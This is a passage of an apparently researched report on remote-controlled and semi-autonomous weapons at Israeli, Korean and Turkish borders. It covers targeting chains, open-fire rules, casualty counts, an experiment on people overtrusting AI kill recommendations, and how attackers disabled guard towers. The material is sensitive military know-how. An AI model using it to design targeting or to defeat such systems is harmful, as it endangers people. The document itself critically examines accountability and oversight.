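Tear gas kills and disables a much smaller share of the people in the studies, but it affects far more people at once. About three quarters of the injuries in the chemical-irritant review were minor. Canisters can also injure people by hitting them. They and other munitions caused 231 of the injuries, 63 of them severe, including head injuries and loss of sight. Longer exposure made injuries worse, a particular concern in a camp where people report repeated gassing in their own homes. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights' *As Tear Gas Injures More Than 119,000 People* (2023) reports that chemical irritants had injured at least that many people at protests worldwide since 2015.

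### Whether distance and better aim reduce harm

The medical evidence supports the army's accuracy argument. In the review by Haar and colleagues, 261 of 310 eye injuries (84%) caused permanent blindness, while only 7 of 738 injuries to the arms and legs (about 1%) caused permanent disability. A weapon that reliably hit people in the legs instead of the face would prevent most of the lasting damage.

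An operator in a tower may also aim better than a soldier in the street. Research cited by INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights found that stress makes people much less accurate with less-lethal launchers, and an operator behind a wall is under less physical threat. A motorised mount is also steadier than a person's hands. Ballistic tests suggest that newer projectiles, fired at the distances their makers intend, are precise enough to stay within the lower third of the body.

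INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights give sponge rounds a minimum range of 10 to 15 metres and a maximum effective range of only 50. The 2024 Hopper brochure advertises a station that can lock onto, track and shoot at ground targets up to 500 metres away by day, or 800 with a better camera, but it lists only rifle calibres. Software that steadies a launcher cannot steer a sponge round after it leaves the barrel, and Haar and colleagues note that the wide, blunt shape of most such projectiles makes their flight unpredictable.

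People at a checkpoint may stand almost directly beneath a turret, closer than the minimum range. The software could block shots at that distance, but neither the army nor Mor is reported to have said that it does.

Mor told Euronews that "none of the bystanders can be hit". That claim is too strong for any projectile. Several studies in the review by Haar and colleagues recorded rounds that struck bystanders or peaceful demonstrators instead of the intended person, and even a perfectly aimed round can still hit someone who moves into its path after it is fired.

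Residents of al-Aroub complained mostly about tear gas. Better aim helps little with gas, because the cloud drifts away from where the canister lands.

Harm also depends on how many shots soldiers fire, which the accuracy argument leaves out. Suppose, using invented figures, that soldiers firing by hand hit someone in the head with 6 of every 100 rounds, and that a turret halves this to 3. If the turret makes firing so easy and safe that soldiers shoot 300 rounds instead of 100, head injuries rise from 6 to 9. A turret could equally make soldiers more patient. Abu Hishesh's remark that the turret was "even faster than the soldiers" is a reason to count the rounds, but it does not prove that soldiers fired more.

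The army could settle much of this with records from the pilot showing how many rounds were fired, from what distance, and which part of the body each one hit. It would also need the same figures for soldiers firing by hand at similar protests.

### How software can sway the operator

An operator watches the street on a screen where software may already have marked people. Automation bias, which can make soldiers trust a false alert at a turnstile, could therefore also affect the operator's choice of target.

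*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured this tendency in two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot, which had warned them that it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed with their answer. They could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

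The robot's advice was random, which the participants did not know. They followed it anyway:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to kill when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people whom the robot contradicted did worse than chance. A humanlike appearance made little difference. Participants still changed 65.1% of their answers when the "robot" was a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box, which is the version closest to a label on an operator's screen.

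The experiments were well designed. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, and the second experiment reproduced the main result with a larger and more varied group. But the task was a memory test that did not resemble real military procedures, and the researchers call for more studies with soldiers and police. Participants also never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the advice was useless. They resisted the advice somewhat more when they had first identified the target as civilians, which suggests some reluctance to kill on a machine's recommendation.

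A much simpler experiment suggests the same thing. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, 35% of participants named a particular person as a terrorist after learning that an AI had done so. Nobody in the group that wasn't told about the AI's choice named that person.

None of the published accounts suggests that the West Bank turrets advise operators whom to shoot, so these percentages do not apply directly to them. A more likely danger is that an operator reads a mark meaning "person detected" as "suspect". Both Hopper brochures also advertise the transfer of targets between systems, and an operator who receives a target from another sensor may assume that somebody has already checked it. The 2026 brochure also advertises joint control of several stations, which could leave less time to look at each picture. It is not known whether the army uses either feature in the West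 Bank.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see a computer's advice, or showing it only when they ask. An earlier study found that such steps reduced misplaced trust in AI, although its participants were planning healthy meals. The equivalent for a turret might be requiring the operator to record what a person has done before the software will lock on.

### What the army has not published, and what became of the pilot

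The army has not released the information that outsiders would need to judge the turrets:

- **Results of the pilot.** These would include the number of rounds fired, how many hit the intended part of the body, and any technical faults.
- **Firing rules.** The army told Euronews that it regulates the turrets like any other weapon in its arsenal. It did not publish the rules on warnings, minimum distance, children or who must approve a shot.
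- **Injury records.** No public record shows whom the turrets have hurt, or whether the army checks on people after firing at them.

Such secrecy is common. Rohini Haar, lead author of *Lethal in Disguise 2*, said that police in the vast majority of countries have almost no duty to report their use of crowd-control weapons. Secrecy also limits what anyone can learn from hospitals, because a doctor who treats a fractured cheekbone usually cannot tell whether a turret or a soldier's launcher fired the round. The news reports from 2022 do not identify anyone injured by a turret, but this is weak evidence that there were no injuries.

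It is unclear whether the army ended the pilot, extended it or made the turrets permanent. The army declined to tell the Associated Press whether it planned to install them elsewhere in the West Bank. The detailed reports on the pilot are from autumn 2022.

In May 2026 Israel's Defense Ministry ordered SMASH Hopper stations for 6.7 million shekels, with options that could bring the total to 14.6 million. The Jerusalem Post (2026) and Israel National News' *Smart Shooter to supply drone-intercept systems* both described the stations as meant to counter drones on the northern border. All Israel News' *IDF expands deployment of AI-powered SMASH Hopper defense systems* linked a follow-up order to the same threat and said the army had used versions of the Hopper "for several years", but did not name Hebron or al-Aroub. Smart Shooter lists urban operations and border protection among the Hopper's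 uses, but none of these reports connects the 2026 orders to a checkpoint.

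## Remote live fire at the Gaza fence and the Yellow Line

The Israeli army began installing remote-controlled machine guns along the Gaza fence in 2008. Unlike the turrets in Hebron and al-Aroub, they fire live ammunition. Soldiers call the system Roeh-Yoreh, Hebrew for "sees-shoots", and English-language reports also call it See-Shoot, Spot and Strike or Sentry Tech. Rafael, an Israeli state-owned arms company, makes it.

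The army wanted guns that could use the sensors it already had along about 60 kilometres of border. The Dish's *Robot Guns* (2007), quoting the trade paper Defense News, described the plan during final testing. Ground sensors and aircraft would send aiming information to the guns. Once someone had verified and authorised a target, an operator in a command centre would push a button to fire.

A senior Israeli official told Defense News that "nobody has any business approaching our border fence", according to Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying "See-Shoot" RWS Along Gaza*. On that view, being near the fence was reason enough for suspicion.

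### From the spotter's alert to the shot

Haaretz's *Lethal joysticks* (2010), whose reporter watched soldiers train, gives the fullest description of the towers. Each tower has a camera and a heavy machine gun under a metal dome. The operators sit several kilometres away, in an operations room at battalion headquarters. At the time they were all women, and each had spent at least a year as a lookout on the Gaza border.

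A reporter visited one of these rooms, at Nahal Oz, for NPR's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016). Each lookout watched three screens with five views apiece and could switch between colour, black-and-white and heat images. When a Gazan came too close to the fence, the lookout marked the spot with a red diamond. This set off a siren and put the location on a map that commanders and troops could see.

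Haaretz reported the steps that lead from there to a shot:

1. The lookout judges whether the person is a civilian or an attacker, partly from their gait and what they are carrying. The army calls this "incriminating".
2. The shift commander examines the same screen and, if she agrees that there is an incident, alerts the battalion's operations room.
3. The battalion commander or deputy decides whether to use the tower. The commander may order the operator only to open the dome, as a threat, or to fire near the person.
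4. A qualified lookout takes the controls, aims with a joystick and presses a button. The gun has two safety catches, and an officer in the next room controls one of them.

The procedure takes less than two minutes. Several people can stop a shot, which is more supervision than most soldiers with rifles have. But they all depend on the same picture and on the lookout's reading of it. Major Uri Avital, who headed the professional department of the army's Field Intelligence Corps, called the lookout "the professional, the authority" on identification. If her superiors usually defer to her, the four approvals may reflect only her judgement.

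The army may once have meant to remove some of these steps. TRT World reported that Barbara Opall-Rome, who covered Israel for Defense News, had told Wired that the designers intended a closed loop that needed no human input. Commanders would have to approve each shot until the army trusted its sensors and had trained its operators. Rafael stressed that a human operator still had to make the final decision, and the later accounts from lookouts all describe someone giving permission. If Opall-Rome was right, the approval requirement was a policy that the army could change.

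The army would not tell Haaretz how many people the towers had killed, but the newspaper reported that the total was apparently several dozen by mid-2010. Few of these deaths are documented individually. In December 2009 the towers fired on four people heading for the northern part of the fence, killing two and wounding a third, according to a Jerusalem Post report summarised by JMCC, a Palestinian media centre. An attack helicopter then fired on the group. The Jerusalem Post described all four as terrorists. The National reported in 2010 that the two dead had been several hundred metres inside Gaza, and that the army enforced an unmarked no-go zone up to 300 metres deep.

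### How attackers disabled the towers on 7 October 2023

The towers failed at many points when Hamas led its attack on southern Israel. Halevy, a retired colonel who commanded field-intelligence units and now runs a company that equips control rooms, reconstructed the first minutes in *Courage Under Fire* (2023). At 6:25 a.m. people the lookouts had taken for farmers pulled hidden explosives from the ground, ran to the fence and breached it. Gunmen fired rocket-propelled grenades at the observation and communication towers. Drones and paragliders then dropped explosives on the remote-controlled guns and on cameras mounted high above the fence.

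Halevy wrote that this disrupted some of the guns. An account from Yiftach, an outpost near the northern end of the fence, suggests that the failure there was not complete. Isabella Sanger, a lookout, told ynet's *Battle at Yiftach Outpost* that colleagues had said all five of the outpost's guns were down. She found one camera that still worked, fired a test round and got clearance to shoot. Her first shots missed. She then aimed at the point where the attackers would reach the fence and killed them when they arrived. At Nahal Oz, attackers broke into the command centre and killed lookouts and commanders there.

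The guns had no soldiers beside them to drive off a drone, and a gun was useless once its camera was broken, even if the gun itself was intact. Sanger's account also bears on the common argument that people should be taken out of the decision because human approval is too slow in an attack. She asked for clearance even during an invasion and still hit her targets. One case cannot settle the argument, but the damage to the cameras and guns seems to have hurt the defenders more than the wait for permission did.

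CTech's *Arrow developer IAI unveils new autonomous border defense system* describes a network of sensors, robots and armed drones run by a small team of operators. Boaz Levy, chief executive of Israel Aerospace Industries, another state-owned arms company, called the system "autonomous" and presented it as a response to the failures of 7 October. The article does not specify whether an operator would approve each strike.

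### The plan for the West Bank

In December 2024 Israel's Army Radio reported that the army would install dozens of Roeh-Yoreh systems in the West Bank. According to Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*, the army would place them at settlement entrances and "key control points", starting with the most dangerous places. Production had already begun, and the army had chosen its 636th reconnaissance unit to operate them. The stated aim was to prevent armed attacks and infiltration into settlements.

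No public report confirms that a tower of this type is in use in the West Bank, so the plan is evidence only of what the army intended.

The move would change what the operator has to judge. At the Gaza fence, the army had forbidden people to come close, so it could treat almost anyone who did as a suspect. But a Palestinian who lives near a checkpoint has to walk up to it to get home. Bashar Qaryouti, an anti-settlement activist, warned in The New Arab's *Israel expands use of dystopian technology in the West Bank* (2024) that such a system could misidentify people and lead soldiers to act against someone who was not a target. Such a mistake is much more likely to kill with live ammunition than with the sponge-tipped rounds used in Hebron.

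### The open-fire rules at the 2018–2019 fence protests

On 30 March 2018 tens of thousands of Palestinians gathered near the Gaza fence to demand an end to Israel's blockade and the return of refugees to their former homes. Protests continued, mostly weekly, until December 2019. Many people stayed hundreds of metres back, while others threw stones and firebombs, burned tyres, flew burning kites into Israel or tried to cut through the fence.

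Soldiers used both live fire and tear gas. Truthout's *Israel's Quadcopter Drones Have Become a Weapon of Everyday Killing in Gaza* reports that reservists used Matrice 600 drones, a Chinese civilian model, to drop gas canisters on demonstrators, causing severe injuries. A canister dropped from the air can land well behind the people at the fence, among families and medics who pose no threat to the fence.

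Israeli and Palestinian human rights groups, including Yesh Din and ACRI, asked Israel's High Court to stop the live fire. They argued that the protests were civilian events governed by law-enforcement rules, which let soldiers shoot only at someone who posed an immediate danger to life. The army's orders also let soldiers shoot at the legs of "main inciters", people they judged to be leading or stirring up the crowd.

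The state replied that the protests were part of its armed conflict with Hamas, which it accused of using the crowds as cover. It said soldiers fired at people's legs only as a last resort, after warnings and less-lethal weapons had failed. The state argued that soldiers had to act before the danger was immediate, because a crowd that broke through the fence could reach them or Israeli villages within minutes. It kept the full orders secret but offered to show them to the judges in private, an offer the petitioners refused.

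On 24 May 2018 three judges unanimously rejected the petitions. They accepted that the orders, as the state described them, were lawful, but said the court could not determine in those proceedings whether soldiers had followed the orders in particular shootings. They left that question to the army's inquiries.

A commission of inquiry appointed by the UN Human Rights Council examined the shootings at the protests from 30 March to 31 December 2018. It held 325 interviews and meetings and collected more than 8,000 documents, including medical records and drone footage. Israel did not cooperate or let the investigators in, so they lacked the soldiers' accounts and the army's recordings.

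The commission reported in February 2019 that 189 Palestinians had died at the protests, 183 of them from live ammunition. The dead included 35 children, three clearly marked paramedics and two clearly marked journalists. Live ammunition wounded another 6,106 people. Four Israeli soldiers were injured at the protest sites. The commission attributed the live fire to snipers, so these figures are evidence about open-fire rules, not the remote-controlled towers.

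It found reasonable grounds to believe that the live fire was unlawful in all but two incidents. In one, demonstrators may have been taking part in hostilities, and in the other they may have posed an imminent threat to soldiers. Israel rejected the report as biased.

The court reviewed written orders and the commission reviewed shootings, so they were partly answering different questions. But they disagreed directly about "main inciters". The commission found no basis in international law for shooting someone because of their role in a crowd. An order that permits this lets a soldier fire without first deciding that the person is about to hurt anyone.

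### The orders at the Yellow Line

Since the ceasefire of October 2025, Israeli forces have stayed behind the Yellow Line, which has replaced the fence as the main place where soldiers fire on people who come too close. The line is temporary under the ceasefire plan, but the army's chief, Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, has called it "a new border line", according to Middle East Eye. In July 2026 the Associated Press (2026) found in satellite images that the army had built more than 14 miles of earthen barrier, and the army confirmed it had put a physical barrier near the line.

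The line also moves. It enclosed 53% of Gaza in October 2025 and well over 60% by June 2026, according to Drop Site News' *In Campaign to Seize More of Gaza, Israel Expands Attacks on Palestinians*. The army marks parts of the line with yellow concrete blocks and shifts them as it advances, so Palestinians on the permitted side can find themselves close to the forbidden side overnight. +972 Magazine's *'Where are the mediators?'* (2026) reports on soldiers firing at civilians whom the moving line had caught off guard. It includes the story of Mohammed Suleiman, who took Gaza's main north–south road to visit his parents in early May and nearly died on the way.

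As early as November 2025, residents described daily gunfire. One was Amer Taimeh, who lived in two tents on the rubble of his family's house, 300 metres from the Israeli-held zone (Mohanna, 2025, *Fear reigns on Gaza's yellow line*).

Israeli officers later described the orders behind the gunfire to ynet. One said that his battalion commander used to brief troops that any adult who crossed the line was subject to "shoot to kill". Brigadier General Liron Batito, commander of the Gaza Division, had recently replaced this with a procedure for arresting suspects that allows, at most, shots at the knees. Several officers said that Batito attributed the change to criticism of particular shootings. In one, soldiers shot a Palestinian who used crutches. In another, they killed two aid truck drivers.

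The army denied the officers' account. It said its rules of engagement had not changed and that soldiers must remove any threat while avoiding harm to uninvolved civilians as far as possible. It described the matter as a clarification of procedures after incidents it considered problematic.

Both accounts could be true. The written rules may always have required a threat, while battalion commanders briefed their soldiers to shoot any adult who crossed. In that case the failure lay in the briefings, and an inquiry that examined only the written rules would miss it. The army has published neither the rules nor the briefings.

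Some officers objected to the new procedure. A reserve officer called it "the start of a slippery slope" and preferred the earlier "simple instruction". Others feared that Hamas would see it as weakness. They accepted that people cross every day and that not all of them are fighters, but suspected Hamas of sending some civilians to test how soldiers respond.

### Who died near the line, and from which weapons

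UN investigators have counted deaths near the Yellow Line several times. The counts differ because they cover different periods and because some include reported deaths, while others include only deaths the UN has verified. The table lists them with the earlier tolls at the fence and the weapons named in each source.

| Place and period | Deaths | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza fence, 2008 to mid-2010 (Haaretz) | Apparently several dozen | Machine guns on Roeh-Yoreh towers |
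| Fence protests, 30 March to 31 December 2018 (UN commission) | 189 | Live ammunition for 183, which the commission attributed to snipers |
| Near the Yellow Line, October 2025 to 21 January 2026 (UN Human Rights) | At least 167 reported | Gunfire and shelling in the incidents described; no breakdown |
| Near the Yellow Line, October 2025 to 5 February 2026 (Reuters) | 152 verified | Shooting, according to a UN official; no breakdown |
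| Drone attacks across Gaza, October 2025 to 21 January 2026 (UN Human Rights) | At least 87 reported | Drones, type not specified |
| All of Gaza, October 2025 to mid-April 2026 (UN) | 685 verified | No breakdown |

The January figures come from UN Human Rights' *Gaza* (2026), which lists the drone deaths among those far from the line. Reuters' *UN Raises Alarm over Israel's Killings of Gazans Near Armistice Line* (2026) reports the 152 verified deaths, about a third of all those the UN had verified by then. The 152 included 24 boys and 11 girls, although the order the officers described applied only to adults. Either soldiers fired on children despite the order, or they could not tell a child from an adult at that distance, or some of the children died from shells or from shots meant for somebody else.

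Ajith Sunghay, who heads the UN human rights office for the Palestinian territories, told Reuters that the civilians did not appear to have put soldiers' lives at risk. Some were going about daily activities. He said that killing people merely for being near the line would be a war crime. The army did not immediately respond to the allegation, but has said that its fire near the line is meant to stop militants. The pattern seemed to have continued by July. The UN's *Israeli attacks on Gaza intensify amid surge of West Bank settler violence* (2026) reported that soldiers appeared to fire routinely on Palestinians merely for being near the line.

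None of these counts attributes a death at the Yellow Line to a remote-controlled tower. Drop Site News mentions tanks, gunfire and quadcopters, small drones that soldiers use to watch and sometimes to shoot.

The Israeli army has reportedly brought remote-controlled guns inside Gaza on cranes. The New Arab's *Civilians in Gaza reportedly under fire from 'killer cranes' deployed by Israel* (2026) reports that the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights counted 23 cranes with machine guns and cameras, and that soldiers operate some of them remotely. The centre's researchers said that fire from the cranes had killed and injured civilians. In The National's *Israeli surveillance cranes mounted with machineguns add to psychological pressure in Gaza* (2026), Kobi Michael, an Israeli security researcher, said that rubble blocks the view from the ground, so the army needs height to see whether Hamas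 is rearming.

The National also reported a death that may have been caused by a gun mounted on a crane. On 13 June 2026 a bullet hit Khalil Al Masri, 42, in the chest as he sat with friends at a café in western Gaza City, far from the line. Local investigators told his family that no drone had been overhead and that they had found no source of gunfire nearby, so the shot had most likely come from a crane to the east. They reached this conclusion by elimination, and a stray bullet from a soldier's gun could have left the same evidence. The army has not commented. If it has firing logs for the crane guns, they could show whether one fired in that direction at that minute.

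### Armed quadcopters

Quadcopters can carry a rifle to places that no tower overlooks. Sadeq Abdelhafiz told Truthout that one opened fire at a burial in Gaza City on 10 June 2025, and that his friend Mustafa Mushtaha died after a bullet hit him in the back as the mourners left.

The most detailed study, *Lethal Precision Without Accountability* (Syed, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University's Costs of War project, combined medical records from Gaza with an analysis of the bullets. Mimi Syed, an American emergency doctor, documented 18 children with gunshot wounds in August and September 2024. The people who brought them to hospital blamed quadcopters in about 90% of the cases. Most of the children had a single small-calibre wound to the head, neck, chest or abdomen, and many were reportedly walking or playing when they were shot.

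The paper analyses five of these cases closely. In three of them, scans suggest that the bullet came down at an angle of roughly 30 to 60 degrees, steeper than a shot from the ground. To hit someone at 30 degrees from 200 metres away, a sniper would have to be about 115 metres up (200 × tan 30°), higher than almost any building in Gaza. A drone can hover at that height.

The evidence still has serious limits:

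- **One doctor chose the cases.** Syed saw dozens of similar injuries but had time to document only 18. They cannot show what share of wounded children had been shot from drones.
- **Witnesses identified the weapon.** A drone may have been overhead while a soldier elsewhere fired the shot. In two of the five cases the child arrived dead, and the paper gives no bullet angle for either.
- **The calibre fits other weapons.** The paper identifies the bullets as 5.56-millimetre rounds, which ordinary Israeli rifles also fire. This helps to rule out the main Hamas rifle round but not a soldier on the ground.
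- **The angle depends on posture.** A child who bends forward changes the path of the bullet through the body. A stray bullet near the end of its flight also falls steeply and may lodge in the body. Syed and colleagues consider stray fire improbable because there were so many single, well-placed wounds.
- **Outsiders cannot check the wounds fully.** The paper replaces the photographs with sketches that an AI program made from them, because the originals were too graphic.

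Together, the testimony and the scans make it likely that drones shot some of these children, but they do not prove it in each case or show who gave the order. Syed and colleagues write that the extent of such attacks is "still unclear". The 18 cases predate the Yellow Line by more than a year. The paper cites one later incident, in December 2025, in which a quadcopter reportedly chased and shot a 70-year-old woman and her son about a kilometre from the line.

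The paper is more persuasive on how oversight differs between weapons. One to three soldiers can launch and fly a small armed drone, usually within 1 to 5 kilometres. The front-line unit controls it directly, and a higher headquarters does not normally watch the same picture. A Roeh-Yoreh shot, by contrast, needed a lookout, a shift commander, a battalion commander and an officer with a second safety catch. If the paper is right about how Israeli units use the drones, the army has moved remote live fire from a weapon with several checks to one that may have almost none.

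Syed and colleagues argue that the harm comes from how the army uses the drones, not from the technology itself. A drone that hovers close to its target should let an operator see more than a distant sniper can, and should endanger fewer bystanders. They recommend digital records of each strike and independent investigations.

### Why a location rule is easy to automate

An order to shoot anyone who crosses a line bases the decision to fire on where a person is instead of on a judgement about that person. To decide whether someone is a threat, an operator has to look at their hands, what they are carrying, how they move and whether they respond to a warning. Under the order, the operator would shoot a man on crutches as well as a man with a rifle, even though the two require different responses.

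Software can already detect a person in a camera image, estimate their position from the camera's direction and a distance reading, and compare that position with a line on a digital map. If the person is on the wrong side, it can alert the operator or, in a fully autonomous weapon, fire. It does not need to recognise the person's intentions, which is much harder. At Nahal Oz in 2016, a lookout still marked people by hand when they came too close to the fence, but a computer could have applied the same test.

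No public evidence shows that software at the Yellow Line fires on people by itself. The danger is that a rule based on a person's location leaves the operator so little to decide that removing the operator would seem a small change.

Such software would also make mistakes that are hard to see when the rule is simple. For example, if a camera's direction were wrong by half a degree, the estimated position of a person one kilometre away would be off by nearly 9 metres (1,000 × tan 0.5°), which could put them on the wrong side of the line. Even if the map is right, a person may have no way of knowing where the line is, because soldiers moved it overnight. Sunghay told Reuters that nobody clearly knows where the line starts or ends, or when it moves.

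The best argument for a location rule is that on 7 October, some of the first attackers looked like farmers and deceived lookouts who judged people by their appearance. A clear boundary also gives civilians a rule they can follow, at least in principle. The army told Reuters, in *Israel's yellow line, a shifting edge of war pushing Gazans from home*, that it was marking the line clearly to reduce the risk of contact between troops and civilians. Seven residents said people in some affected areas had received warnings by text message or drone loudspeaker before they had to leave.

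Warnings and markings can keep people away, but straying across a line does not make someone an attacker. Soldiers have also acted on the false assumption that an area was empty. In testimony about the 2014 invasion of Gaza, reposted by Jews for Justice for Palestinians as *IDF command*, an infantryman recalled his orders: "There aren't supposed to be any civilians there. If you spot someone, shoot."

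An order to shoot anyone who crosses a line also weakens later inquiries, because a video of the person crossing is enough to show that the soldier obeyed it. The investigator then has no reason to ask what the soldier thought the person was about to do, although the legal standard for lethal force depends largely on that.

On 8 July 2026 ACRI asked the defence minister, the head of Southern Command and the military body that coordinates civilian affairs in the territories to cancel the policy. ACRI's *Civilians Near or Crossing Gaza's Yellow Line Face Death* (2026) cites UN data showing that at least 224 Palestinians were shot near the line or west of it between October 2025 and February 2026. The figure counts people shot rather than deaths, and ACRI does not break it down by weapon. Reut Shaer, the lawyer who wrote the appeal, argued that the policy violates the right to life and the duty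 to distinguish civilians from people taking part in hostilities. ACRI wants the army to repeal any order that permits live fire solely because someone has approached or crossed the line, and to require soldiers to assess whether each person poses an immediate and concrete threat.

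## Armed and less-lethal systems at other borders

South Korea keeps remote-fired machine guns at its border, and Turkish newspapers have described guns on the Syrian border that would fire automatically at anyone who came too close. Greek police have used a truck-mounted sound device on the frontier with Turkey. In India, police have dropped tear gas from drones at the boundary between two Indian states. The United States runs hundreds of unarmed camera towers that detect and track people. The evidence is strongest for South Korea and the United States, and weakest for Turkey.

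### South Korea's remote-fired guns

The Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) is a strip of land about 250 kilometres long that has separated the two Koreas since the armistice of 1953. South Korean soldiers watch the North from guard posts inside it. At one post, near Cheorwon, they had a K-6 heavy machine gun that they could fire from a control room without exposing themselves. They tried to use it on 3 May 2020, after North Korean bullets hit the post. Yang, who covers the military for the newspaper Asia Economy, reported the sequence:

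1. At 7:41 a.m. soldiers heard the bullets strike the outer wall, and the post's commander sounded the alarm.
2. At 7:56 the battalion commander, who was on the way to work, ordered the post to fire back.
3. From 8:01 to 8:04 the post's commander tried to fire the K-6 remotely. Soldiers made three attempts to get it working, but the firing pin had broken.
4. At 8:13 the regimental commander, who was watching by video, ordered them to use a lighter gun instead. They moved it into position and fired 15 rounds.
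5. At 8:18 the division commander ordered them to fire the K-6 by hand, and they fired another 15 rounds.

Senior officers ordered every shot, and software had no reported part in the decisions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said a battalion commander normally has to order fire from a weapon as heavy as the K-6, although a post's commander may act first. The first shot in reply came 32 minutes after the first impact, and 15 of those minutes passed before anyone gave the order. The broken gun probably accounts for much of the remaining delay. Its failure also forced soldiers to fire by hand, which the remote system was supposed to make unnecessary. In *Three Unresolved Questions About the GP Shooting*, Yang listed poor upkeep of the weapon among the matters the military's account had not resolved.

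The United Nations Command, the US-led force that supervises the armistice, sent a multinational team to the post the next day to investigate. United Nations Command (2020) concluded that both sides had violated the armistice, the North by firing four rounds and the South by firing back. The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission observed the investigation.

The South Korean military cooperated fully with the team, but North Korea never formally answered the team's request for information. The team could not determine whether the North had fired deliberately, although the South Korean military had described the shooting as accidental. Yang and Lim, in *UN Command Announcement Reveals Built-Up Resentment... Sparks for Wartime Operational Control Transfer*, called the publication of the findings unprecedented and reported that it could add to friction between the command and the South Korean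 government. The team examined only whether the shots had broken the armistice. If a remote-fired gun wounded someone in the zone, establishing who was to blame would require a different kind of inquiry.

### The dispute over the SGR-A1

The SGR-A1, a sentry gun built by the South Korean company Samsung Techwin, is more famous than the gun at Cheorwon, but much less is known about how soldiers have used it. The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border* reported on the South Korean government's unveiling of an armed guard robot for the border. The Commerce Ministry said the robot could fire a machine gun or rubber bullets and, by day, distinguish people from vehicles up to 1.2 miles away. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) says the SGR-A1 can issue spoken warnings, recognise raised hands as surrender and fire a light machine gun up to 800 metres. The army reportedly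 first tested it in the DMZ in 2010 and had several in service by 2015.

Nobody outside the army and Samsung has established whether the robot can fire without an operator's command. In 2007 the head of the Samsung team, Myung Ho Yoo, said "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green took "should" to imply that the robot was able to decide for itself. One word is weak evidence for that, but Velez-Green also cited a report for the US Office of Naval Research and several news outlets. A Samsung spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically. Samsung had a commercial reason to say this, because the idea of a killer robot on the border had brought South Korea bad publicity.

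Velez-Green thought an automatic gun would be justified in the Korean Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) because several attacks at once could overwhelm an operator, and a stronger defence might deter North Korea from attacking. Samsung's engineers had reportedly programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy, which Velez-Green considered reasonable because civilians could not enter. Velez-Green accepted that the same gun would do more harm than good on the US–Mexico border, where very few of the people crossing are military threats.

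But South Korean guns should not fire on everyone in the DMZ. South Korean soldiers enter it on operations, and North Koreans sometimes defect across it. Yang's *GOP and Coastal Border Security Systems Were Both Inadequate* describes a controversy over surveillance equipment that failed when someone defected over the eastern fence in 2020. A defector who does not hear the warning, or does not know which gesture the software recognizes as surrender, would look like an intruder.

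### South Korea's plans for fewer guards

South Korea plans to rely more on remote-fired weapons. On 19 October 2026 the army told the National Assembly's defence committee that it would give border units more fixed remote fire-control systems and attack drones, along with walking robots and scout drones for surveillance. Segye Ilbo's newspaper report on the hearing, *육군 'GOP 경비여단' 창설 추진...군단별 DMZ경계작전 일원화*, adds that the defence ministry wants to cut border guards from 22,000 to about 6,000 by 2040. The army's list, as reported, does not include the SGR-A1, and it is unclear whether any of those guns remain in service.

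*South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) reports that software already analyses surveillance footage at front-line units such as the 22nd Infantry Division. The main reason is a shortage of conscripts. According to *South Korea plans major cut to frontline troops* (Yun, 2026), critics doubt whether technology can fully make up for the missing soldiers. Each remaining operator may also have to watch more cameras and control more guns.

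The United Nations Command also helps check new systems before the army uses them in the DMZ. After a North Korean landmine injured three South Korean soldiers in September 2026, the army's chief of staff, General Kim Kyu-ha, proposed sending in robots and drones in place of soldiers. Kim acknowledged that one might stray across the line between the two Koreas and set off an incident. According to The Korea Times' *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (2026), the army, the defence ministry, the Joint Chiefs and the command were studying how to use them safely. Choi warns that faster decisions would leave the two sides less time to communicate in a crisis.

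Border cameras also need security inspections. South Korean military security inspectors found malicious code, designed to leak military secrets, in a coastal surveillance system. Yang reported that Ha Tae-kyung, an opposition lawmaker, made the inspection results public. Ha blamed a Chinese supplier.

### Turkey's armed towers

In May 2016 the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak described a plan for the Syrian border that would have gone further than anything documented in Korea. Aselsan, a Turkish military electronics company, would equip a tower every 300 metres with machine guns, thermal cameras and loudspeakers. If anyone came within 300 metres of the border, the loudspeakers would play a recorded warning to leave in three languages, and if the person stayed, the gun would fire automatically.

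A tower that worked this way would be an autonomous weapon system that fired based on a target's location. Yeni Şafak's *Turkey starts building automatic shooting gun towers at Syrian border* attributed the plan to the defence ministry. But Daily Sabah (2016), another Turkish newspaper, said the ministry had not commented on the report.

The evidence that Turkey built such towers is weak. In January 2019 Daily Sabah (2019) reported that armoured towers about eight metres high carried "smart weapons" and an automatic announcement system. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey improves border security with smart system* used almost the same words and credited the equipment with preventing many illegal crossings. The two reports probably share a source, so the second adds little evidence. It is also unclear from the phrase "smart weapons" whether a soldier fires them.

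Turkey appears to have scaled the plan down. A tower every 300 metres along the 911-kilometre wall would have meant about 3,000 towers, but ECRE, a European alliance of refugee organisations, cited media reports that the finished wall would have 67 "defensive towers" and 67 watchtowers. The Jordan Times described a more conventional border, with soldiers patrolling around the clock and thermal cameras on steel watchtowers.

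ECRE cites a count by the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, of 165 Syrians killed by Turkish border guards in 2016. No published investigation attributes a death to one of the automatic towers, and the towers' condition in 2026 is unclear. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye reinforces Iraq border with security walls, high-tech systems* describes a section of the Iraqi border where cameras feed a monitoring room in an army outpost, and soldiers can then respond.

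### Sound cannons on the Evros

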